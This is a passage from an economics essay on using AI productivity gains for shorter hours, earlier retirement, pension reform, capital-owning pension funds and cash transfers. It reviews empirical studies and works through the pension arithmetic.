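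Larger employers mostly seem to want more output. Yasmeen Ahmad of Google Cloud, who advises big companies on AI, told Lichtenberg that executives are quietly keeping the efficiency gains and are "a little bit nervous" about what that implies. Michael Manos, the Dun & Bradstreet executive who wanted more work out of the time saved, was blunter than most. These remarks come from a handful of managers, so they show how some executives think but not what the average firm does.

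Lichtenberg cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who observed that technology workers using AI felt more capable but also busier and less able to switch off. Boston Consulting Group found more mental fatigue among people who constantly supervise several AI tools, and called it "AI brain fry". If AI makes each hour of work more tiring, the case for shortening the 40-hour week is stronger.

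The Korean workers who spent the time AI saved them on leisure at work got a little of the gain, but half an hour of idle time at a desk is worth much less than a free afternoon, and workers keep it only until a manager notices.

Employers lose output when they cut working hours. The Busan Metro cut them partly to end a dangerous night shift, the engineering firm to keep its young staff, and Convictional to get better ideas. Employers without such a reason are likely to use the productivity gain to produce more or shrink their payroll. Axios reports that firms that answer to investors strongly prefer layoffs to shorter hours.

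## What earlier retirement does to jobs and health

Employers who resist a shorter week have often welcomed early retirement, because it lets them shrink their workforce without layoffs. *In medio stat victus* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2021) finds that people in rich countries tend to retire earlier where the law makes dismissal harder. It also notes that employers' associations often oppose a higher pension age, even though a higher age should lower employers' contributions.

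As unemployment rose from the 1970s, European governments encouraged earlier retirement because they hoped older workers would make room for younger ones. Britain introduced the Job Release Scheme in 1977 to let older workers retire early and free their jobs for the unemployed. In September 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, told workers in Lille that they could now retire at 55, and asked them to do so to "provide jobs for your sons and daughters". When France lowered its pension age to 60 in 1983, the employment ministry expected this to add to the jobs it credited to earlier schemes. As late as 1987, the British Labour Party promised that extending the Job Release Scheme to all men over 60 could take as many as 160,000 people out of unemployment.

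Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2009) collected these statements in *Social Security Programs and Retirement Around the World*. They warn that governments sometimes made the argument about young people after the fact. In 1972, when hardly any young Germans were out of work, West Germany began letting men retire at 63 and women at 60.

### Is the number of jobs fixed?

Like Baker's job estimate, Mauroy's appeal relied on the lump-of-labour assumption, here that every older worker who stays on keeps one younger person out of a job. The history of women's employment gives good reason to doubt this. Between 1960 and 2007, the number of women in the American labour force rose by almost 48 million, while the share of men with jobs changed little.

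Older workers might still be a special case, so Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption in 12 rich countries, with data going back to the 1960s in some of them. In simplified form, they estimated

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *E* + controls

*Y* is the percentage of 20–24-year-olds with jobs and *E* is the percentage of 55–64-year-olds with jobs. The controls account for output per person, economic growth, the size of manufacturing, lasting differences between countries, and events that affected every country in the same year. If the number of jobs were fixed, *b* would be negative. In the versions with all the controls, *b* was positive: a rise of one percentage point in *E* was associated with a rise of 0.54 to 0.91 percentage points in *Y*.

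They also looked at what happened after particular reforms made it easier to retire.

| Reforms | Period | Older people with jobs | 20–24-year-olds with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1972 | 1972–76 | −7 points | −2 points |
| Denmark, 1979 | 1978–83 | −23 points (men aged 61–65) | −4 to −5 points |
| France, 1971–83 | 1971–93 | −21 points | down by about as much |

Employment among men in their early sixties fell at a similar pace in Britain and France until 1983. Britain then wound down its scheme, while France kept the pension age of 60. Over the next ten years, youth employment barely changed in Britain but fell substantially in France.

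These results don't prove that keeping older people at work creates jobs for the young. Recessions destroy jobs at every age, and the German figures cover the oil crisis of 1973. Gruber and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, but an effect of 0.9 suggests that their data still included some of the rises and falls in employment that all ages share. The Danish evidence is also weaker than they claim. They argue that worries about young people probably didn't prompt the reform, yet they quote the labour minister in 1978 calling youth unemployment "perhaps the most serious problem of today".

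The evidence still counts against the assumption that each retirement opens a job for a young person. If it were true, changes this large should have visibly affected youth employment, but they did not in any of these countries. Pension contributions may be part of the reason. Earlier retirement doubled the contribution rate in the example economy, and if employers have to pay part of such an increase, hiring anyone becomes more expensive.

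### What happened in firms that had to keep older workers

A pension reform in Italy gave economists a sharper test. In December 2011, when the country was close to losing its lenders' confidence, a new government raised the requirements for a pension by up to six years for some workers, with less than a month's notice. One man born in 1950 had planned to retire in December 2012 and had to wait until September 2017. Nearly 90% of Italians retired within a year of qualifying, so firms suddenly had to keep workers they had expected to retire.

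Boeri and colleagues compared about 80,000 private firms with more than 15 employees. In an early version of the study, summarised on VoxEU, they estimated that for every five workers kept on for a year, a firm hired about one fewer young person. They attributed 36,000 of the 160,000 youth jobs lost at such firms to the reform. In the published version, they found a similar effect on workers under 30 but a much bigger one on people aged 30 to 55. For each older worker the reform kept in work, a firm lost 0.2 young workers and 0.7 middle-aged ones.

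A fixed number of jobs can't explain this, because firms' total staff fell by 0.7 for each worker held back, rather than staying the same. Boeri and colleagues think that many firms couldn't afford the extra wages in a recession when credit was scarce. Middle-aged workers cost more than young ones, and Italian courts protected them less than older ones. Some of the loss may have been unrelated to the reform, because firms that had been shrinking for years had stopped hiring and so had more staff near retirement. Boeri and colleagues try to correct for this by using differences in death rates between regions and industries, but the result is probably too imprecise to support their headline estimate of 50,000 lost jobs.

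When older workers retire later, colleagues who keep their jobs could lose promotions. Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, studied firms with 10 to 200 workers. When the people close to retirement had to stay an average of one year longer, their younger colleagues' wages grew 2.5% more slowly than before, so a raise of €1,000 would have become €975. Wage growth slowed by 8% in the third of firms that had been shrinking and hardly slowed in the fastest-growing third. Firms also laid off 10% more people and hired 2% fewer. The largest losses, up to €2,951 over four years, fell on workers over 55 who were not yet close to retirement and were presumably next in line for the senior jobs.

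Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter (2021), in *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes*, studied the same reform and found the opposite. In firms with at least 50 employees, a 10% increase in the number of older workers led to 1.8% more young workers and 1.3% more middle-aged ones. Output grew in step with employment, and labour costs per worker didn't change. They attribute this to experienced staff having skills that firms can't easily hire for, so keeping them longer makes it worthwhile to employ more people alongside them.

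Carta and colleagues think their results differ from those of Boeri and colleagues mainly because the two studies measure the shock differently. Carta and colleagues compare the number of workers kept from retiring with the firm's whole workforce, while Boeri and colleagues control for the firm's existing share of older staff. Firm size probably matters too, because a company with thousands of employees can usually find another senior post for someone who deserves promotion, while a workshop with 20 people may have only one foreman.

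In 1999 Germany announced that women born from 1952 onwards would have to wait at least three years longer for an early pension, which gave firms more than a decade to prepare. *Crowded Career Ladders?* (Badalyan, 2025) finds that firms made almost no changes in advance. Once the women reached 60, each one who stayed reduced outside hires by about 0.63 and colleagues' promotions by about 0.46. Middle-aged women lost the most promotions. Colleagues in other occupations lost nothing on average, and their wages rose slightly where the older women had specialised knowledge. So the crowding-out in Italy wasn't only a result of the crisis or the short notice.

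All these reforms made people work longer. Using a productivity gain to let people retire earlier may not simply have the opposite effects. In 2014 Germany let people who had contributed for 45 years retire on a full pension at 63, up to 29 months earlier than before. Klemm (2025), in *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption*, finds that the most affected firms hired more people, but more people also left, and total employment settled lower. The firms cut investment in the first year, and their staff were less likely to report new technology at work between 2016 and 2020. These effects were concentrated in firms with up to 60 employees. Klemm argues that the retirees knew how the old machines and software worked together, and left before they could teach anyone.

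### How both results can be true

Firms have limited payrolls and senior posts, so an older worker who stays can easily keep a colleague from being promoted or an applicant from being hired. But the applicant may find work elsewhere. If 100 older workers stay and, at Badalyan's rate, their firms hire 63 fewer people, the economy loses 63 jobs for newcomers only if no other employer hires those people. Comparisons between firms can't show whether other employers do, and Boeri and colleagues admitted that less exposed firms may have hired more because of the reform.

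*Does a Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?* (Bertoni and Brunello, 2020) compares whole local labour markets in Italy, so it accounts for people who are turned away by one firm but find work at another. For every 1,000 older workers the 2011 reform affected, 273 fewer young people had jobs. According to the University of Padova's summary of the study, 199 fewer people in the middle age group and 833 more older people had jobs. The net gain was 361 jobs, and the two younger groups together lost a little over half as many jobs as older people gained. Pension reforms that Italy had made while its economy was growing had a similar effect on young people.

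Over decades, the loss to young workers can shrink further as firms expand and new ones start up. Older workers who stay on also earn and spend more, and they pay contributions instead of drawing a pension. This is why the 12-country study can find no loss to the young, while studies of firms find one within a year or two.

Which result matters more for AI depends on whether there are growing employers to hire the workers others no longer need. In the past there usually were. If AI cuts the demand for labour in only some industries, employers elsewhere will probably still be growing, and paying people to retire early would mostly reduce the number at work. If AI cuts demand in most industries at once, conditions will be more like those in the shrinking firms Bianchi and colleagues studied, where older staff did hold back their colleagues. Early retirement could then save some younger workers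 from layoffs and open up some promotions.

Even then, it wouldn't create many vacancies. A firm that lets a 60-year-old accountant go because software now does half the accounts has little reason to recruit a 25-year-old accountant. Mauroy asked parents to give up their jobs for their children, but in this case the job would disappear when the parent left. Early retirement would still shift the loss of work to older people, and a 60-year-old with a decent pension can bear it more easily than a 35-year-old with a mortgage. But somebody has to pay for the pension, and Klemm's results suggest that losing experienced staff too quickly could delay the technology that is supposed to make earlier retirement affordable.

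### What retirement does to health

People who retire early die younger on average, but this is weak evidence of how retirement itself affects health, because illness is a common reason to stop work. The better studies look at people who retired because a rule changed or because they reached a particular age.

Americans can first claim a Social Security pension at 62, and about a third do. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, used the exact dates of birth and death of the whole US population to compare deaths just before and just after age 62. Male mortality jumped by 2%. The change for women was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

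A 2% rise in deaths across all men could reflect a much larger rise among those who retired. Only about one man in ten stops work on reaching 62, so if all the extra deaths were among those men, their risk of dying rose by about 20%. A 62-year-old American man has a little over a 1% chance of dying within a year, so this would mean roughly one extra death a year for every 400 men who retired. The comparison covers only the period soon after men turn 62, and it can't show whether those who died would otherwise have lived for months or for decades.

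Evidence from Austria covers a longer period. In the late 1980s the government extended unemployment benefits for older workers in regions hit by the decline of the steel industry. Men there could leave work up to three and a half years earlier than men elsewhere and live on benefits until their pension started. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2010) found that early exit raised blue-collar men's chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, or about 13%. A 2020 revision estimated that leaving one year earlier raised the risk of premature death by 6.8% and shortened life by about 0.2 years. Neither version found harm to women. Heart disease accounted for many of the extra deaths, which suggests that the men's habits worsened when they stopped work.

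When the Swedish armed forces were shrinking in the 1990s, they offered army officers aged 55 and over an early pension, instead of the usual one at 60. *Is an Early Retirement Offer Good for Your Health?* (Hallberg, Johansson and Josephson, 2015) followed the officers' health up to age 70 and found that the offer led to fewer deaths and less time in hospital.

How people left work is a more likely explanation for these differences than how hard their jobs were. The Austrian men had more exhausting jobs than the Swedish officers but fared worse after leaving them. They left through unemployment, in regions where the main employers were cutting jobs, and many may have had little choice. The Swedish officers were free to turn down the offer to retire early, and they had a secure pension and probably some standing in their community. Americans who claim at 62 are somewhere in between. They choose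 when to claim but accept a permanently smaller pension, and some claim because they have lost a job.

The three studies cover such different groups that they can't separate the effects of choice, income and occupation. They do give governments a reason to offer earlier retirement rather than force it. They also show why a lower pension age can be bad for some people even if they are free to keep working, because employers may use it to get rid of them. Korinek and Juelfs's suggestion that society could come to see the end of work as a kind of retirement looks more promising for the Swedish officers than for workers in the Austrian steel regions.

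### Who gets the extra years

A lower pension age gives everyone who reaches it the same number of extra years of retirement, but those years are a much larger share of a short retirement than of a long one. In *The Growing Gap in Life Expectancy by Income*, the US National Academies of Sciences (2015) projected that among American men born in 1960 who reached 50, the poorest fifth would live to about 76 on average and the richest fifth to almost 89. For men born in 1930, the gap was five years.

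If the pension age fell from 65 to 62 and every man lived exactly as long as the average for his group, the poorest fifth would get 14.1 years of pension instead of 11.1, an increase of 27%. The richest fifth would get 26.8 years instead of 23.8, an increase of 13%.

Spending the same money on larger pensions would favour the rich. If one man from each group receives the same annual pension, paying both for three more years costs six years' worth of pension. For that sum, the government could instead keep the pension age at 65 and raise both pensions by 17%. Over their lifetimes, the poorer man would collect an extra 1.9 years' worth and the richer man 4.1.

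Pensions usually rise with past earnings, so three more years of pension are worth more dollars to a well-paid man. They total $45,000 on a pension of $15,000 a year and $120,000 on one of $40,000. The poorer man still gains more relative to what he had, but whether he gains overall depends on who pays for the extra years.

Many countries let people claim their pension early in return for a smaller one, which suits people who expect to die young. Germany normally deducts 0.3% for each month, or 10.8% for three years. With the American lifespans, claiming three years early at that deduction would give the poorest fifth the equivalent of 1.5 more years of full pension over their lifetimes and leave the richest fifth's total almost unchanged. But the people who would gain most from claiming early are often those who can least afford to live on 89% of a small pension.

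### Leaving after a set number of years, or gradually

A pension age based on years worked is meant to help people who started young. Someone who has paid contributions since 18 reaches 45 years at 63, while a graduate who started at 25 would reach them only at 70 and so would normally use the ordinary pension age. Since people with less schooling start work earlier and tend to die earlier, this can be fairer than one age for all. Germany's 2014 rule spared a worker who retired 29 months early a deduction of 8.7%, or about €99 a month on the standard pension of €1,136.

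The rule doesn't help people who can't build up 45 years because of illness, unemployment or time out of work. Boeri and colleagues describe a woman born in 1951, with several breaks in her contributions, who planned to retire in November 2012 but had to wait until August 2018 under Italy's requirements. A rule based on years worked therefore rewards long, steady careers, which many skilled manual workers have but many of the poorest people lack. It also tends to take away the long-serving staff whom Klemm found hardest to replace.

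Gradual retirement would address that problem. A worker who goes half time from 49 to 65 gives up as many hours as one who retires at 57, and has 16 years to train a successor. The worker also keeps an income, a routine and some contact with colleagues, which might prevent some of the harm seen in Austria. But a half-time manager still occupies a senior post that somebody else is waiting for.

Pension rules often discourage people from cutting their hours at the end of a career. Older Italians' pensions depended on their wages in their last five years at work, so moving to half time during those years could cut a pension severely. In 1996 Germany began to subsidise part-time work before retirement, but it let people average their hours over the whole period. Most of those who joined worked full time for the first half and then stopped, so they retired early rather than gradually.

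## What pays for larger or earlier pensions

A government that lets people retire earlier adds to pension spending that is already rising. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* show public pension spending growing from 8.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 10.0% in 2050, on average across 32 countries. The EU figures come from the European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report, which projects that the EU average will rise from 9.9% to 10.9%.

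| Public pensions, % of GDP | 2023–24 | 2035 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 15.5 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| France | 14.1 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Spain | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Norway | 11.1 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Germany | 10.2 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Canada | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| United States | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Australia | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 7.7 |

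The average projected increase in pension spending is small compared with the population ageing that drives it. OECD countries had 33 people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20–64 in 2025 and will have 52 in 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). If pension spending grew as fast as that ratio, it would reach about 14% of GDP. The projections stay near 10% largely because governments have passed laws that raise pension ages and let pensions fall behind wages. Using an AI gain to pay for earlier or more generous pensions would reverse some of those changes.

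Long-term projections can also change quickly. France's official pensions council, COR (2026), now expects pension spending to rise to 15.3% of GDP by 2070, mainly because it has cut its assumed fertility rate from 1.8 to 1.45 children per woman. It expects the system's revenue to fall from 13.9% to 12.9% of GDP over the same period.

COR has calculated three ways to balance the French system in 2070, each changing one of the three terms in the contribution identity. People could retire at 67.6 on average instead of 64.6, the average pension could fall from 45.3% of average earnings to 37.9%, or the levies that fund pensions could rise from 30.0% of earnings to 35.6%. The last two options close the same gap between spending and revenue, one by cutting pensions 16% and the other by raising levies 19%.

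France and Italy already fund part of their pensions from sources other than wages, which a pension system would have to rely on more if wages shrank. Contributions supply two-thirds of French pension revenue, and taxes supply most of the rest. In Italy, contributions cover at most three-quarters of pension spending, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

### The American cut in 2032

In the United States in 2026, employers and employees each pay 6.2% of wages up to $184,500 into Social Security. Social Security can't borrow, so when its reserves run out, benefits have to fall to what the contributions will cover.

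The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in 2032. Its income would then cover 78% of benefits, so a pension of $2,000 a month would drop to $1,560 unless Congress acted. If Congress let the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund, the money would last until 2034. Income would then cover 83% of benefits, falling to 65% by 2100. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) puts these shares at 86% in 2034 and 60% in 2100.

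Over 75 years, the gap equals 4.42% of taxable payroll, the total wages subject to contributions. Raising the combined contribution rate from 12.4% to about 16.8% would close it, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Social Security’s Financial Outlook* (2026). The American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) estimates that closing the gap would take 31% more income or 25% lower benefits. An American government that wanted to use AI's gains for larger pensions would first need a lot of money to pay the pensions it has already promised.

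### Why a year of earlier retirement costs twice

When someone retires a year early, the pension system loses a year of contributions and pays an extra year of pension. In the example economy of 75 workers and 25 pensioners, a worker contributes $8,100 a year and a pensioner receives $24,300. Each person who moves from work to retirement therefore costs the system $32,400 a year, a third more than the pension alone.

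The rest of the government loses money too, because retired people usually pay less income tax and spend less. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, estimated in *Situation financière et perspectives du système de retraites* (2025) that setting the minimum pension age at 63 instead of 64 would cost the pension system €5.8 billion in 2035. The cost to French public finances as a whole would be €13 billion, or about 0.4% of the country's present GDP.

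For *Le pilotage de l’équilibre financier du système de retraite* (2026), COR asked three teams of economists to model a higher minimum pension age, the opposite of earlier pensions. They found that raising it by a year would eventually add 210,000 to 240,000 jobs and improve the public balance by 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP. Cutting pensions or raising contributions would also improve the balance, but either would shrink the economy slightly. COR adds that working longer would reduce people's free time, and that the effect on their wellbeing is hard to judge.

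Raising the pension age saves less at first than it seems to. French government statisticians estimate that other benefits absorb nearly a third of the pension savings in the short term, because some people spend the extra year on sickness pay, unemployment benefit or income support. Lowering the pension age would save some of the money spent on those benefits.

Early retirement is expensive when jobs are plentiful, but it would cost much less if AI eliminated many of them. The French estimates assume that most people who retire early would otherwise have worked and paid contributions. If a 62-year-old has already lost their job and cannot find another, those contributions are lost whether or not they retire. The extra cost of an early pension is then only the difference between the pension and the unemployment benefit it replaces.

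### When a productivity gain helps

A system that relies on wages collects

*c* × *t* × *s* × *Y*

Here *Y* is output, *s* is the labour share, *t* is the fraction of wages subject to contributions and *c* is the contribution rate. AI should raise *Y*, but it may lower *s* by shifting income to profits, and *t* by shifting pay to people who earn more than the contribution ceiling. The cost of pensions depends on whether they rise with wages or prices.

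The table applies this to the example economy, with a 25% productivity gain and a contribution rate of 15%. In the last row, average pay rises by 25% but the whole increase goes to people already earning above a contribution ceiling.

| Where the gain goes | Contributions | Cost of 25 pensions | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $607,500 | $607,500 | 0 |
| All wages; pensions follow wages | $759,375 | $759,375 | 0 |
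| All wages; pensions follow prices | $759,375 | $607,500 | +$151,875 |
| Profits only | $607,500 | $607,500 | 0 |
| Pay above the ceiling; pensions follow average wages | $607,500 | $759,375 | −$151,875 |

If all wages rise and pensions rise with them, pensioners get 25% more money and nobody's contribution rate goes up. But these larger pensions use up the whole gain, so none of it is left to pay for earlier pensions.

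Higher productivity can fund earlier retirement only to the extent that pensions rise less than wages. If pensions follow prices, the system has a surplus, which the government could use to let everyone retire about two years and four months earlier at the same 15% contribution rate. But the pension would stay at $24,300, falling from 45% to 36% of the average wage.

Real systems mix the two rules. In the United States, a new pension reflects the growth of average wages but then rises only with prices. Suppose people draw a pension for 20 years and it starts at 45% of the average wage. If wages grow 1.14% a year faster than prices, as the Trustees assume, the average pension being paid is worth about 40% of the average wage. If wages grow 1.64% a year faster than prices, it is worth 38%, and the pension bill falls by about 5% relative to wages. Wages would have to outgrow prices by more than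 4% a year to shrink the bill by the 25% needed to close the American gap.

France links pensions more heavily to prices, both those already being paid and much of what workers have earned towards future ones. COR expects this to lower retired people's average living standard from 100% of the national average in 2023 to 90% in 2070, though it would still rise in absolute terms. The Cour des comptes compared productivity growth of 0.7% and 1% a year and found that the faster rate improved the system's balance by less than €1 billion in 2035 and around €7 billion in 2045. Its conclusion that productivity made little difference slightly understates the effect, since €7 billion is nearly a quarter of the deficit it expected in 2045, and the faster rate raises productivity by only about 6% over two decades.

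The last row of the table is the worst case. A $10,000 raise brings Social Security $1,240 if it goes to an American who earns $60,000, but nothing if it goes to one who earns $200,000. The second raise still pushes up the national average wage, which the government uses to calculate everyone else's new pensions. The ceiling on taxable earnings also rises with the average wage, so the system recovers part of the loss.

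After Congress last overhauled Social Security in 1983, the share of earnings subject to contributions fell substantially until 2000, as high earners' pay grew faster than other workers' pay. It has stayed near 82.5% since. The Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v. 2032* reviews what lawmakers missed in 1983 and lists AI among the shocks they could miss in the next reform.

### What AI might do to payroll taxes

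The American projections already allow for a moderate AI boost. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) assumes that productivity will eventually grow by 1.63% a year, compared with 1.36% from 2005 to 2024. The actuaries see no consensus on the size of AI's effect. If AI does raise productivity for a time, they expect it to help lift growth from its recent pace to the assumed average. An AI boom of that size would therefore help keep the 4.42% gap from growing but would not shrink it.

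Only part of that 1.63% reaches taxable wages. The actuaries subtract 0.35 percentage points because consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces, 0.09 because more pay takes the form of benefits such as health insurance, and 0.05 because working weeks get slightly shorter. That leaves real wage growth of about 1.14%. They subtract nothing for a falling labour share because they assume that workers' pay and benefits stay a constant fraction of GDP.

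A fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% over 25 years would take another 0.7 points a year off wage growth, leaving about 0.4%, which is below the 0.53% in the Trustees' most pessimistic assumptions. Productivity would then have to grow by about 2.4% a year for wages to grow as fast as in the Trustees' central forecast.

The most useful estimates so far cover the whole federal budget. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175% in 30 years. In their mildest scenario, AI makes the economy 16% larger by then, everyone's income rises in proportion, and debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than projected. Only two of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, including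 spending on pensions that rise with prices. Dynan and colleagues warn that this saving may be partly illusory, because voters may not accept pensioners falling so far behind workers.

In their most extreme scenario, the economy is 35% larger after 30 years, but 6% fewer people work and the whole gain goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt falls by 49 points, whereas it would fall by 94 if high earners received part of the gain as wages. The fall is smaller because they put the tax rate on this capital income at 15%, compared with 25.9% for the top fifth's income in general.

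Social Security would do worse than the rest of the budget. Profits are not subject to payroll tax, and in this scenario the people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. Payroll tax revenue would be up to 6% lower than without AI, even though the economy would be more than a third larger. The loss would be smaller if the people who lost their jobs had mostly been low-paid. People who lost their jobs would also build up smaller pensions, which would save the system money at their expense.

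ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, thinks a permanent loss of this kind is very unlikely, because displaced workers have moved into new occupations after every earlier wave of technology. It advises governments not to redesign taxes around a fall in wages that may never happen. It also asks how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped. In the example economy, after a 25% productivity gain, the labour share could fall from 60% to 48% before total wages, and so contributions, began to shrink.

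ITIF is right that revenue need not fall when the labour share does. The Trustees' latest forecast supports this, since it raises expected wage growth up to 2036 in line with faster productivity growth. But pensions need revenue to rise, because the number of pensioners is growing and level contributions will pay each of them less every year.

### Pensions that own capital

A funded pension can draw income directly from profits. Suppose the whole productivity gain in the example economy goes to owners, so that profits rise from $2.7 million to about $4.39 million. Wage contributions would bring in nothing extra, but a pension fund that owned 9% of the firms would receive an additional $151,875 a year, enough to raise each pension by $6,075. Contributions would have gained the same amount if all wages had risen by 25%.

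Norway has the best-known fund of this kind. Since 1996 it has put its oil and gas revenue into what is now called the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad and holds about 70% of its money in shares. In 2025 the fund was worth around 20 trillion kroner, or $2 trillion, for a country of 5.6 million people. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. Three per cent of 20 trillion kroner is 600 billion, or roughly $10,000 a year per resident.

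Norway's Government Pension Fund Global owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and its largest holdings have included Nvidia and Microsoft. When AI profits push up those share prices, the Norwegian government can spend more even if wages in Norway don't rise. Despite its name, the fund pays into the government's general budget and not to pensioners. Ordinary public pensions cost Norway 11% of GDP.

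Canada's approach is closer to a conventional pension. The Canada Pension Plan pays benefits based on past earnings and used to rely almost entirely on current contributions. Between 1997 and 2003 the government raised the contribution rate from 6% to 9.9% of covered pay, and an independent board now invests what the plan doesn't need for current benefits. High profits make it easier for politicians to keep contributions down or expand benefits, but they don't automatically make pensions larger, because a formula sets the amounts.

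In Australia, employers must pay 12% of wages into each worker's own investment account, up from 3% in 1992. The state pension is means-tested, which is why Australia's public pension spending is so low in the OECD figures. Those figures leave out employers' contributions, so the system looks much cheaper than it is. If AI raises profits, workers' accounts grow without any government decision, but they also shrink when markets fall.

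The balances in accounts like these depend on past earnings. Someone who earns $50,000 for 20 years and then loses the job to AI has had $120,000 paid in, while someone who earns $150,000 for 40 years has had $720,000 paid in. If AI then doubles share prices, the first person gains $120,000 and the second gains $720,000, not counting any earlier returns. The displaced worker gets the smaller share of AI's profits despite having the strongest claim to compensation from them. Norway avoids this because its fund belongs to the country as a whole.

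Market risk affects every design. Norway's fund lost 23% in 2008 and 14% in 2022. A government can spread such losses over many years, as Norway's rule allows. An Australian who planned to retire in 2009 had less time to wait for markets to recover. An AI bust would be a particular problem for a fund meant to share in the AI boom.

Funds also miss some of the gain from AI because they mostly hold listed shares, while private companies have created much of the wealth. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Investing in such companies early would give the public more of the gain, but it would be harder to manage and would produce some embarrassing losses.

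Despite these risks, there is a good case for having both kinds of pension. Wage contributions bring in more when workers receive the productivity gain, and funds earn more when owners receive it. Since nobody knows how workers and owners will share the gain from AI, a country with both kinds is better protected than one that relies on either alone.

### The generation that pays twice

Someone has to buy the shares, and if the firms in the example economy are worth 20 times their annual profit, a 9% stake costs $4.86 million, or $64,800 per worker. Workers who bought it over 20 years would have to save 6% of their pay, or 3.6% if the fund earned 5% a year and reinvested the returns. They would pay this on top of the 15% that already goes to current pensioners. The French union federation CGT raised a similar objection when the Cour des comptes presented its report, saying that funded pensions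 also need contributions from workers or employers and that their tax breaks cost the state about €2 billion (CGT Services publics, 2025).

Norway avoided the double payment because it had oil. Canada spread it over time by raising contributions before most of the baby boomers retired. A government could also borrow money to buy shares, but Dynan and colleagues describe that as a leveraged bet on business profits. If the shares return less than the interest on the debt, taxpayers cover the difference.

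When a pension fund buys shares matters as much as how it pays for them. Once investors expect AI to raise profits to $4.39 million, the same 9% stake costs $7.9 million instead of $4.86 million. The earlier owners keep the increase, and the fund earns only an ordinary return on the higher price. A fund earns more than that if it bought the shares before investors expected the higher profits, or if profits exceed their expectations. American share prices have already risen a long way on hopes for AI, so a country that starts buying now will pay prices that include much of the expected gain.

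## What cash transfers cost and how they change work

A direct transfer needs no shares and no record of contributions, so a government can start paying one as soon as it has the money. Critics usually object that people will stop working and that the country can't afford it. Economists now have good evidence on whether people stop working. Whether the country can afford it is mostly arithmetic, but critics and supporters tend to quote different totals for the same policy.

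### What 1,000 people did with $1,000 a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month without conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month, and a random draw decided who was in each group. All the participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in north Texas or northern Illinois. Their households had an average income of about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by roughly 40%. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, organised the research. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2025) reports how the payments affected work.

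Recipients earned $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments. They worked about 1.4 hours less a week, or roughly 5%, and the share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years, but recipients' earnings grew more slowly.

The estimated employment effect has grown since the first version of the study, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). That version put the loss at 2.0 percentage points and $1,500 a year. The estimate depends heavily on the data source. Participants' survey answers still give a loss of only 2.2 points, while employers' reports to state unemployment agencies give 6.6. The 3.9-point estimate combines the two. Employers' reports leave out gig and contract work, but the surveys show no sign that recipients had switched to it.

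Recipients mostly didn't use the security of the cash to find a better job, retrain or start a business, although supporters of cash transfers often hope they will. The average spell out of work lengthened from 7.8 months to 8.6, yet the jobs people found were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but weren't noticeably more likely to do it. Some younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients spent most of the money on everyday expenses, as one would expect of people who had been short of it.

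### How much free time the money bought

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Their households' other income fell by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents for each dollar received. Participants and their partners together worked 2.4 hours a week less, or 125 hours a year, which is about three weeks of full-time work. In effect, the average household gave up about $26 of income for each extra hour of free time and had $8,100 of the transfer left.

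Partners accounted for a large part of this. Only a third of participants lived with a partner when the study began, so those partners may have cut their hours by more than the participants did. Vivalt and colleagues hadn't planned this test in advance, which makes the result less certain. Participants without children cut their work more than parents did. According to time diaries participants filled in on their phones, the freed hours went mainly to leisure, and some to driving around and other activities. Parents didn't spend more time on childcare.

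Much of the average fall of 1.4 hours a week came from a few people who were out of work because of the payments, while most recipients' hours changed very little. If those people would otherwise have worked 36 hours a week, a fall in employment of 3.9 percentage points accounts for the entire reduction (0.039 × 36 = 1.4). The surveys' figure of 2.2 points accounts for a little over half of it.

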